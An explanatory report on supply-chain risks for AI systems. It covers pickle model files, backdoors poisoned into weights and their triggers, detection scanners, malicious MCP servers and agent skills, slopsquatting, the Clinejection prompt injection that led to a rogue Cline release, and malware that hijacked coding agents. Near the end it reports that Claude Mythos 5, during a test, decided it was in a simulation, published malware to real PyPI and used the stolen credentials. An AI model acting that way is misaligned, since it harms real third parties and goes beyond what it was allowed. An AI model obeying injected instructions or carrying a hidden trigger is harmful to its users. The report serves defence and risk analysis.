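Waiting before installing new releases also delays security fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 3 August 2026 that attackers linked to China were exploiting new vulnerabilities in under a day. A company that always waits a week could be exposed for most of that week.

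An attacker can exploit a flaw in a package only if they can reach it, as they often can on a public web server, and many programs never use the faulty part. A malicious package, however, can harm any machine that runs it, and does the most damage on developers' computers and build systems, which often hold publishing keys. A reasonable policy is to wait a few days before installing ordinary updates but to immediately install fixes for flaws that attackers can reach.

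Attackers could exploit this exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. The decision to skip the wait should therefore depend on a warning from a source other than the package's maintainer, such as a public vulnerability database. Looking at what changed also helps, because a security fix is often a few lines long, while ChainDrop added 711 kilobytes of deliberately unreadable code.

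Another option is to apply only the fix to the version already in use, as the Linux distribution Debian usually does for its stable releases. This avoids the other changes in a new release, but someone has to do it for every affected package. As AI tools find more real flaws, as they have in curl, there will be more fixes to install quickly and less time to examine each one.

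## Models, training data and agent tools as dependencies

An application built on a language model depends on more third-party material than packages. Its developer usually downloads or rents a model that another organisation trained, largely on text collected from the web, and may add tools and written instructions from public collections. Signing and pinning work on most of these much as they do on packages. But a model is much harder to check than a package, because nobody can read it the way a programmer reads code.

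### Model files that run code

A trained model consists mainly of weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many developers save them in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can call other functions. If an attacker adds an instruction that runs a command, the command runs as soon as somebody loads the model.

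*Beyond F1* (2026), a study of model scanners, notes that Python's documentation warns about this. PyTorch, a common library for building models, can open pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only the functions needed to rebuild the weights. A safer format such as Safetensors removes the danger by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the loading program has no instructions to follow.

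A large survey in *DITTO* (2026) found that people still share pickle files on public stores such as Hugging Face. The paper also presents a scanner that works out what a pickle file would do without running it. On its designers' own test set, the scanner missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. On a real store, where malicious files are rare, false alarms could still outnumber correct detections.

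Avoiding pickle doesn't remove every risk, because the program that opens a model file can also have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) identified flaws in Keras and Skops, two libraries for building or sharing models, that let a model file run code while it loads. Some models also come with separate program files, which need the same scrutiny as any package. A developer who loads only Safetensors files, with an up-to-date library and no extra code, avoids most of this danger. But the file format doesn't affect how the weights make the model behave.

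### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A developer trains a small model to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. An attacker then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with the user. The finished model still corrects ordinary users, but it agrees that the capital is Quito when the question starts with that phrase.

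A malware scanner finds no malicious code in such a model, because the attacker has changed only its weights. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the model has in effect learned a conditional instruction.

Attackers can plant a backdoor by publishing an altered copy of a popular model, or by slipping examples into the data a developer uses for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They can also put text on websites and wait for developers to collect it for pretraining. This last method needs no access to anyone's systems, but it long seemed to require an impractical amount of text.

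### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this percentage soon amounts to more than any attacker could supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work instead. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

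The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they used a standard ratio of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

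Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the extra text did not weaken the attack. This may be because larger models can learn from fewer examples.

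The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

Making a model produce gibberish does little harm. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any text into a particular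 developer's training data, rather than the number of documents they need.

### Poisoning an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful behaviour and included post-training. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands.

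In one version, the trigger was any folder path containing the name of a particular company. Such a path could appear in the ordinary work of that company's staff, so the attacker would not have to plant anything for the agent to read. The researchers ran each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. By this generous measure, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare characters planted in text the agent read, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%.

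Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs, and they scored about as well on tests of ability as agents trained on clean text.

A dangerous backdoor did survive post-training, which answers part of what Souly and colleagues left open. However, it needed far more poison. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in 250 of the earlier study's documents. Hu and colleagues report that the attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier amount. But that result comes from a single training run, and all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters.

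Evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, whereas *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect in post-training. That study planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one name to another. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after instruction training, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two results may differ because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, where further training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison changes during training. All these models are small by commercial standards.

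### Searching for an unknown trigger

Someone testing a model for backdoors does not know which words trigger them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and trying a million per second would take more than 30 years. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared. Retraining a suspect model may not remove a backdoor, since Anthropic showed in earlier work that several kinds of safety training left backdoors in place.

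Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by looking for three signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and may repeat fragments of them, including the trigger, when given only the markers from their chat format. When the trigger is present, the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. It collects text that the model repeats, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs.

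*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 20%. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Microsoft acknowledges that such backdoors are harder to find.

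The scanner may also struggle when the trigger isn't a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's freely generated texts would reveal a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

Customers who rent a model can only send it prompts, so they can't use Microsoft's scanner, which needs the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by feeding each model's answers back to it as new prompts. This found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. On one of the six models, neither method found a trigger. On clean models, feeding answers back caused two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, and repeating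 the prompt caused none in 1,200.

A service can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. Some services save time by having a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats a sudden drop in the acceptance rate as a warning that the large model is behaving oddly. In its main experiments, at most 0.3% of the queries containing a trigger looked normal by this measure. Most false alarms came from harmless queries with short answers. The method can fail if the small model has the same backdoor, because the two models will then agree.

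These detection rates come mostly from backdoors that researchers inserted for testing. An attacker with access to a scanner could keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner no longer finds it.

### Reading a package and sampling a model

A programmer who reads a package's source code can find a line that sends passwords to a stranger and explain what it does. Someone who downloads a full model can also inspect every weight, but nobody can translate those billions of numbers into a complete account of the model's behaviour, so testers have to run it on a sample of inputs. If 10,000 test prompts produce no harmful answer, testers can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar prompts would. This estimate does not cover prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger, because the sample had none.

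Comparing a new version with the old one is also less useful for models than for packages. The malicious file in the ChainDrop packages stood out because it was a large addition to a small library, whereas honest and malicious fine-tuning can both slightly change every weight in a model. Most users cannot rebuild a model to check it, as they can a package, because training a large model is very expensive and a second run rarely gives identical weights. Even an exact copy would contain the backdoor if the poison was in the training text.

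A signature on a model file shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Pinning the file's hash ensures the developer keeps loading the same file. Both protect against an attacker who swaps the file, but they don't help if the publisher trained the model on poisoned text before signing it. Customers who rent a model can't compute its hash and must trust the provider not to change the model behind the name.

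The organisation that trains a model can do more, because it can inspect the training text. Anthropic argues that this favours defenders, since attackers must choose their documents before defenders look for them. A filter could fairly easily remove the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. The more effective documents in Hu and colleagues' study would be harder to catch, because they resembled ordinary technical notes. A developer who downloads the finished model usually can't make this check, because they don't have the training text.

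### A tool server that changes its instructions

People can read the text that comes with agent tools, but it may be different each time. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server offers the tools and supplies a description of each one. The agent's software adds these descriptions to the model's context so that the model can decide when to use each tool. A malicious description is therefore a prompt injection. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Jumping the line* (2025) that it reaches the model as soon as the agent connects. Asking the user to approve each use of a tool comes too late to keep it out.

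*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a malicious server that the security company Pillar discovered in August 2026. The server offered two harmless tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After an agent had used them three times, the server replaced their descriptions with instructions to look for login keys and other secrets and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong.

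The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 proposals in 74 minutes, and most would have added the server's address to a project's settings. When Fogel checked, 19 were closed, four were still open and GitHub showed none as merged. Ordinary review may have been enough to stop this campaign, and the report identifies no victims.

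Fogel recommends that an agent's software fingerprint each tool's description when the user approves the tool. If the description changes, the software should warn the user and require new approval before the tool can influence anything sensitive. This would have exposed the Deadbugz switch. But the fingerprint covers only the description, and a server can change what its code does without changing the description.

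That happened in 2025 with postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email. The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's developer. A user who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe, and a reviewer who compared the two versions could have spotted the line. Pinning doesn't protect users of a server that runs on somebody else's computer, because its operator can replace the code at any time.

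The package imitated a tool from the email company Postmark, which was not involved, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*. A signature tied to the real company would have exposed the imitation, but only to users who checked for one. Koi guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were using it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which conflicts with Koi's account of the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust.

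### Malicious skills in a public registry

A skill is a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that harmful material can be in the instructions, the scripts or the short description that leads an agent to choose the skill. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a skill has the same authority as the agent itself, so a malicious one can use every account the agent is logged in to.

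In early 2026 Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them (12%) were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a human researcher confirmed each finding. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, about 8%.

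Most of the skills had professional-looking documentation for a useful task, such as summarising videos or tracking cryptocurrency. The documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. For Windows users, it came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners could not inspect. Two other skills searched a prediction market as described, but had a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of working code.

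ClawHub was an unusually bad case. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) surveyed other public registries and ran suspicious skills in sandboxes with fake credentials to see what they stole. It confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%, according to a summary in *SKILLLITE* (2026). The survey required stronger proof than a text scan, which may explain some of the difference from ClawHub. A single campaign that uploads hundreds of near-copies can also dominate a young registry.

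Registries have since added scanners, with limited success. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills and flagged 620, and researchers manually confirmed that 400 of these were malicious. Three of the registries, including ClawHub, already checked their skills or claimed to, yet they contained 262 malicious skills that nobody had reported. A person still has to review the scanner's results, since 220 of the flagged skills were not confirmed as malicious. The study's results also don't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

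A person can read a skill's instructions in a few minutes, which they can't do with a large package or a set of model weights. Pinning then ensures that the agent keeps using the text the person read. But the main ClawHavoc skills contained no malware, only directions to download it from elsewhere. The attacker could change the linked content after a reviewer had approved the skill, without changing the skill's text.

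## Attacks that combine hallucination, prompt injection and package compromise

A malicious skill combines a supply-chain attack with prompt injection, because people install it from a registry and its text then gives instructions to their agent. Attackers can also register a package under a name that a model invented, use prompt injection to gain access to a project's publishing keys, or write a package that plants instructions in a developer's coding assistant.

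### Registering the names that models invent

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent, so that the install command in a model's answer fetches the attacker's code instead of failing. This takes little skill or money. The attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions and check which of the suggested packages are missing from the registry. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, putting about 40,000 questions to each of five models cost an estimated $1,160. Anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on users mistyping the names of popular packages, whereas slopsquatting relies on a model's error, which the model may repeat to many people.

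The best-known measurements are now old. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 code samples led to 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average share of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

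The researchers got most of those names by asking each model which packages its code or the task required. The others came from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. A developer whose program fails might well ask the same thing, but the rates don't measure how often a model gives a false name without being asked.

An attacker needs invented package names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not reduce the rate of invented names, which suggests that such a name is often the model's most probable answer rather than a product of random sampling.

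### Newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their hallucination rates of 3.6–5.0% are close to those of the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, did about as well as the others, so the best open models seem to have caught up. The comparison with 2024 is rough, though, because the newer study took package names only from install commands and the lines of code that load packages.

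Smaller open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages, and all of them invented packages. In one model family, increasing the size from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters cut the rate from 35.6% to 12.6% for Python, but only from 49.1% to 44.8% for Rust, a less widely used language. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) also studies Rust, whose packages had received less attention than those of Python and JavaScript.

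The overlap between models in the package names they invent matters more to an attacker than the average hallucination rate. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names came from only one model each. All five newer models, however, produced the same 104 invented names. These make up less than 5% of the distinct names in the study but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of four AI companies.

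Outsiders can't register some of the 104 names. Four npm names are in a section of the registry reserved for the organisation behind Ember, a web framework. PyPI also bans some names, and its security team reported that 41 names from an earlier version of the list were still open to registration. That version also counted some correct lines of code as errors. One independent researcher did the study and has since corrected it against the live registries, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

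### Demonstrations and malicious registrations

In the best-known demonstration, the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", although the correct name is "huggingface[cli]". He published a harmless package under the false name, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison (2024). We can't conclude that models misled 30,000 developers, because automated systems account for many downloads and the false name is close enough to the real one that some people may have typed it without a model's help.

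There is much less evidence of malicious use. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* checked 2,282 package names about six months after models had invented them and found 25 registered. One of these packages contained malware, and npm had removed it. Two others were empty or only reserved the name, and the researcher did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. The malicious package fits the pattern of slopsquatting, but its publisher may have got the name elsewhere, and nobody has shown that a model led anyone to install it.

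The researcher had meant to keep the list of names shared by all five models private, but accidentally published it and left it online for six months. During that time someone registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). Attackers evidently did not rush to use the list, but the main statistical test covered so few names that it could reliably detect only a large increase, such as one from 1% to about 10%.

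The models suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages since removed from the registries. npm now holds 13 of these names, so an attacker can't simply register them again, and the study seems too pessimistic in calling all of them natural targets for slopsquatting.

### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

A program can easily look up each suggested package name in the registry, which catches hallucinated names that nobody has registered. This check fails once an attacker registers a hallucinated name, because the package then exists.

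The same problem affects methods that stop a model from inventing names. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate all package hallucinations by monitoring the model while it writes. In the test of eight models, retrieval reduced the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. If either method takes its list of valid names from the live registry, the list will include the attacker's packages. A company can avoid this by using a list of reviewed packages, but its developers then have to wait for new packages to be reviewed.

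A model's own memory can help detect hallucinated package names. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names belonged to valid Python packages, and three were right more than 75% of the time. Because a model answering from memory doesn't consult the registry, it may still classify a name as invalid when an attacker has recently registered it. It may also misclassify a genuine package that is newer than its training data, so a negative answer is a better reason to check the package than to refuse it.

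An agent that installs packages itself can lower or raise the risk from a hallucinated package name. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails, and the agent can read the error message and search for the right package. If an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds before a person has seen the odd name. None of the rates above come from agents that work this way.

### From an issue title to a release of Cline

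Cline is a free coding agent with more than five million installs. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of it on npm. The attack probably began with another agent, which Cline's maintainers had set up in December 2025 to answer new GitHub issues, the public messages in which users report problems. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) explains how an issue could lead to a malicious release.

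The application put the title of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, could run any command, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Khan tried the attack on his own copy of the project, and in every attempt a planted instruction made the agent install code he controlled. The maintainers could have stopped the attack at this step by letting the agent read files and reply to issues but not run commands or change files. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also advises developers to keep outside text out of prompts, as they keep it out of SQL queries. This is difficult because an agent has to read issues to sort them.

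At this point an attacker would have controlled a temporary machine with few permissions and no publishing keys. But the machine shared a cache of downloaded files with the process that built Cline's nightly release, an automatically published test version. As in the TanStack attack three months later, the attacker could have put malicious files in the cache and waited for that process to load them. Building releases without a shared cache would have stopped the attack there, though each build would have taken a few minutes longer.

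The nightly process had access to keys for npm and for two stores that distribute extensions for code editors. These keys could also publish Cline's official releases, because both stores tie keys to the publisher rather than to a particular extension, and on npm the nightly and official versions shared a package. If the nightly version had used a separate package and publisher account, the attacker could have reached only the people who tested it.

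Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026. He wrote again several times, got no useful answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent and the cache within 30 minutes, according to Snyk, and began replacing its keys. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working keys for Cline, and he passed the message on. Cline replied that it had revoked every old key. But it had deleted the wrong npm key, and a simple test would have shown that the exposed one still worked.

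On 17 February someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, records one change, an install script that added the OpenClaw agent to the user's machine. StepSecurity, which monitors npm, flagged the release after 14 minutes, but it remained the current version for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. Users who blocked install scripts or waited a day before updating would have avoided OpenClaw.

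Version 2.3.0 also lacked the provenance attestation that StepSecurity found on Cline's legitimate releases, so an installer that required one would have rejected it. Snyk writes that Cline moved to short-lived publishing credentials only after the incident, which seems to conflict with StepSecurity's finding. Both may be right if Cline had already begun using them but had left the old key valid.

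### What happened to Cline's users

The damage was small because OpenClaw is an ordinary open-source agent and the rest of the package was identical to the previous version. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the incident did not affect the editor extensions, which an attacker could have used to run code on the machines of all users with automatic updates enabled. GitHub's advisory rated the severity low.

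Still, the installed software, OpenClaw, can run commands, read files and browse the web, and security software has no reason to treat it as malware. The researcher Yuval Zacharia, quoted by Snyk, observed that an attacker who could message such an agent would need no other tool: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." Nobody appears to have used OpenClaw that way in this case.

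It is also uncertain whether the attacker got in through the issue agent. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of a public cache-tampering tool he had written, so someone had probably reached the cache before he published his findings. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious way in, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the injection only as having "reportedly" happened. According to Snyk, an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but by then Cline had closed that route and only the stolen key still worked. The theft of the key and the unauthorised release are established, but the prompt injection is the most plausible explanation of how the theft began, not a confirmed one.

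### Packages that recruit coding agents

Attackers have also worked in the opposite direction, using a compromised package to exploit an agent. In August 2025 they published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Snyk reports that the install scripts started any of three coding agents, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, with their permission checks switched off. The scripts then used the agents to search the machine for secrets and send them out.

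SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that the security company Socket described in February 2026, made a more lasting change. *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the worm was in at least 19 npm packages published under two names. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) notes that the packages imitated popular ones, such as claude-code and supports-color. Once installed, the worm stole credentials and used them to spread through npm and GitHub, much as Shai-Hulud had done.

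The worm also put a rogue MCP server on the victim's machine and, according to SC Media, added it to the settings of any coding assistants it found, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. SecurityWeek reports that the server used prompt injection to make the assistant hand over login keys, cloud credentials and npm keys. The same part of the worm collected the victim's keys for nine AI providers, which a thief could use to run models at the victim's expense.

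Malware already running on a developer's machine can read most of these files without an assistant, but the rogue server probably gave the attackers two advantages. A coding assistant opens files all day, so its searches attract less attention than those of an unknown program. The server may also stay in the assistant's settings after the developer deletes the package, and it could then collect keys created after the infection.

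Warning users when a tool's description changes, as Fogel recommends, would not have exposed this server, because it was malicious from the start. To block it, the assistant would have had to refuse any new server until the user approved it, and store the approvals where other programs couldn't forge them. A sandbox that kept install scripts away from the assistant's settings would have stopped the scripts from planting the server.

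Socket thought the attackers were still testing the worm because it contained an inactive component for disguising its code. The registry has removed all the known packages. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) nevertheless treats SANDWORM_MODE as the beginning of a new class of attacks on developers who work with AI. The Nx attack had used coding agents six months earlier, so SANDWORM_MODE was new only in that it changed which tools an agent would trust in its later work.

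### A model that published malware

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which a model carried out the attack on the registry itself. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests.

In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into the network of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It found a document with instructions for the company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model wrote a malicious package and published it under that name. Slopsquatting works the same way, except that the name comes from a model's hallucination rather than a document.

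Anthropic had said in the prompt that the test had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the test did have access, and the package went to the real PyPI. It was available for about an hour before PyPI's security checks removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

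Early in the run, the model considered that the internet might be real and wrote that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never returned to the question. Anthropic thinks a human tester would have realised that the registry was real after facing the obstacles the model worked through, such as finding an email provider that would let it register for PyPI.

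Anthropic regards the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, although it says that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour. It adds that the safeguards on its released models, which were switched off for these tests, would have blocked the actions. These are the company's own judgements, and it was still arranging an independent review when it published them. Whether or not they are right, the most direct remedy is a firewall, because a sentence in a prompt can't cut off a network connection. A firewall would have kept the package off PyPI whatever the model concluded about its surroundings.

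The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported supply-chain attacks by models without a human attacker, but in simulations. Anthropic's case shows that a current model can find an unclaimed package name, create the accounts it needs and publish a working attack without help. However, the model had been instructed to attack something, so the incident doesn't show that an agent doing ordinary programming would publish malware.

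### Why a chain of unlikely steps can still succeed

An attack that needs several steps can seem unlikely to succeed. If three independent steps each work 2% of the time, one try at the whole sequence succeeds with a probability of 0.02³, or eight in a million.

But an attacker can often work on one step at a time and keep whatever they have gained. If they can try each step 100 times before going on to the next, and the attempts are independent, the probability becomes

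[1 − (1 − 0.02)^100]³ ≈ 65%

This overstates the danger when attempts fail for the same reason or when somebody notices them. But it is closer to what happened at Cline, where the stolen key still worked for eight days after the maintainers had closed the likely way in.

Attackers can also look for projects that are vulnerable at every step. Suppose that among 1,000 software projects, one in five lets strangers send text to an agent that can run commands, one in five shares a cache with its release process, and one in five uses powerful keys for test versions. If these mistakes are unrelated, only about eight projects (0.8%) make all three, but an attacker can search for those eight instead of choosing at random. Cline's public code, for example, included its instructions to its issue agent, with the list of permitted tools. In practice the mistakes probably go together, because a team that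 overlooks one is more likely to overlook the others.

Slopsquatting works the same way. A 4% hallucination rate is an average over thousands of questions, but the attacker registers only the made-up package names that come up repeatedly.

Even when one step rarely succeeds, attackers may also have other ways to reach the next one. If Cline's issue agent had resisted every injection, an attacker might still have found another way to the cache. TanStack's attackers reached its cache by proposing a code change, with no language model involved. The most helpful safeguards are therefore deterministic ones at points where several attack routes meet. If a release process never loads a shared cache, no attack that has to pass through the cache can succeed, however well its first step works. This doesn't stop someone who already holds a publishing key, as LiteLLM's attackers probably did.

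## Managing the risk that remains

A company that uses an agent should expect an attack to get past its safeguards eventually. The risk that remains despite those safeguards is called residual risk. David C writes that no product can remove this risk for prompt injection, and he advises buyers to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" such attacks. Somebody in the company has to decide how much risk to accept and reconsider that decision when the agent or the attacks change.

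Risk managers treat this as a cycle. Suppose a company has an agent that reads invoices sent by email and pays them. The company would:

1. List everything the agent can reach, such as the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank account.
2. Estimate how often an attack would succeed and what it would cost.
3. Choose safeguards.
4. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Monitor the agent for attacks and mistakes.
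6. Respond to incidents, then revise the list and the estimates.

The list is easy to get wrong, because one kind of access often leads to another. An agent that can read a mailbox can also read any password-reset links that arrive there, so it may be able to enter accounts that nobody connected it to. David C suggests assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The company then doesn't have to guess what wording might fool the model.

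### Estimating a year's losses

The figures here are invented. An attacker sends a company one targeted injection a day, hidden in an invoice. Each has a 0.2% chance of success, and each success costs the company $500,000. The expected number of incidents in a year is 365 × 0.002 = 0.73, and the expected loss is 0.73 × $500,000 = $365,000.

The company can now compare safeguards.

| Safeguard | Incidents a year | Loss per incident | Expected yearly loss |
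|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.73 | $500,000 | $365,000 |
| A model half as easy to fool | 0.365 | $500,000 | $182,500 |
| A cap on the loss | 0.73 | $20,000 | $14,600 |
| Both | 0.365 | $20,000 | $7,300 |

The cap saves $350,400 a year, so it is worth having if it costs less than that in software, staff time and delayed payments. To save as much with a better model alone, the company would need one that let only 0.008% of attacks succeed, or one in 12,500. It would also struggle to confirm such a low rate, which would take tens of thousands of test attacks.

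The cap has to cover the whole incident. If the bank blocks single payments above $20,000 but allows repeated payments, a hijacked agent can still cost the company $500,000 in 25 payments. A payment limit also doesn't protect the confidential prices in the mailbox, so the company has to estimate the loss from a leak separately.

An expected loss is an average over many years. With these figures, the company has about a 48% chance of no incident in a given year, a 35% chance of exactly one and a 17% chance of two or more. A first year without an incident is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

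The method is more dependable for hallucinations because usually no attacker is trying to cause them. If an assistant answers 100,000 questions a year and gets 1% wrong, the company can expect about 1,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the yearly total will usually be within about 6% of that.

### Where the estimate fails

The success rate is hard to choose because it depends heavily on how people use the agent. The 0.2% in the example equals Claude Opus 5's rate for single attempts in one Gray Swan test. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment. But when that model used extended thinking and worked through a screen as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

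The expected loss in the example is zero using the coding result and about $32 million using the 17.8% figure. VentureBeat advises companies to ask vendors for separate rates for each kind of use and for repeated attempts, and to pay for independent tests before deployment.

The formula also treats each day's attempt as unrelated to the last, but an attacker who succeeds on Monday will probably try the same invoice on Tuesday. If the company takes ten days to notice, each initial success could lead to ten losses, and the expected yearly loss could reach about $3.65 million. A cap of $20,000 a day would reduce that to about $146,000. The number of attempts can also change, because a low cap makes the company a less attractive target and news of a successful theft may attract more attackers.

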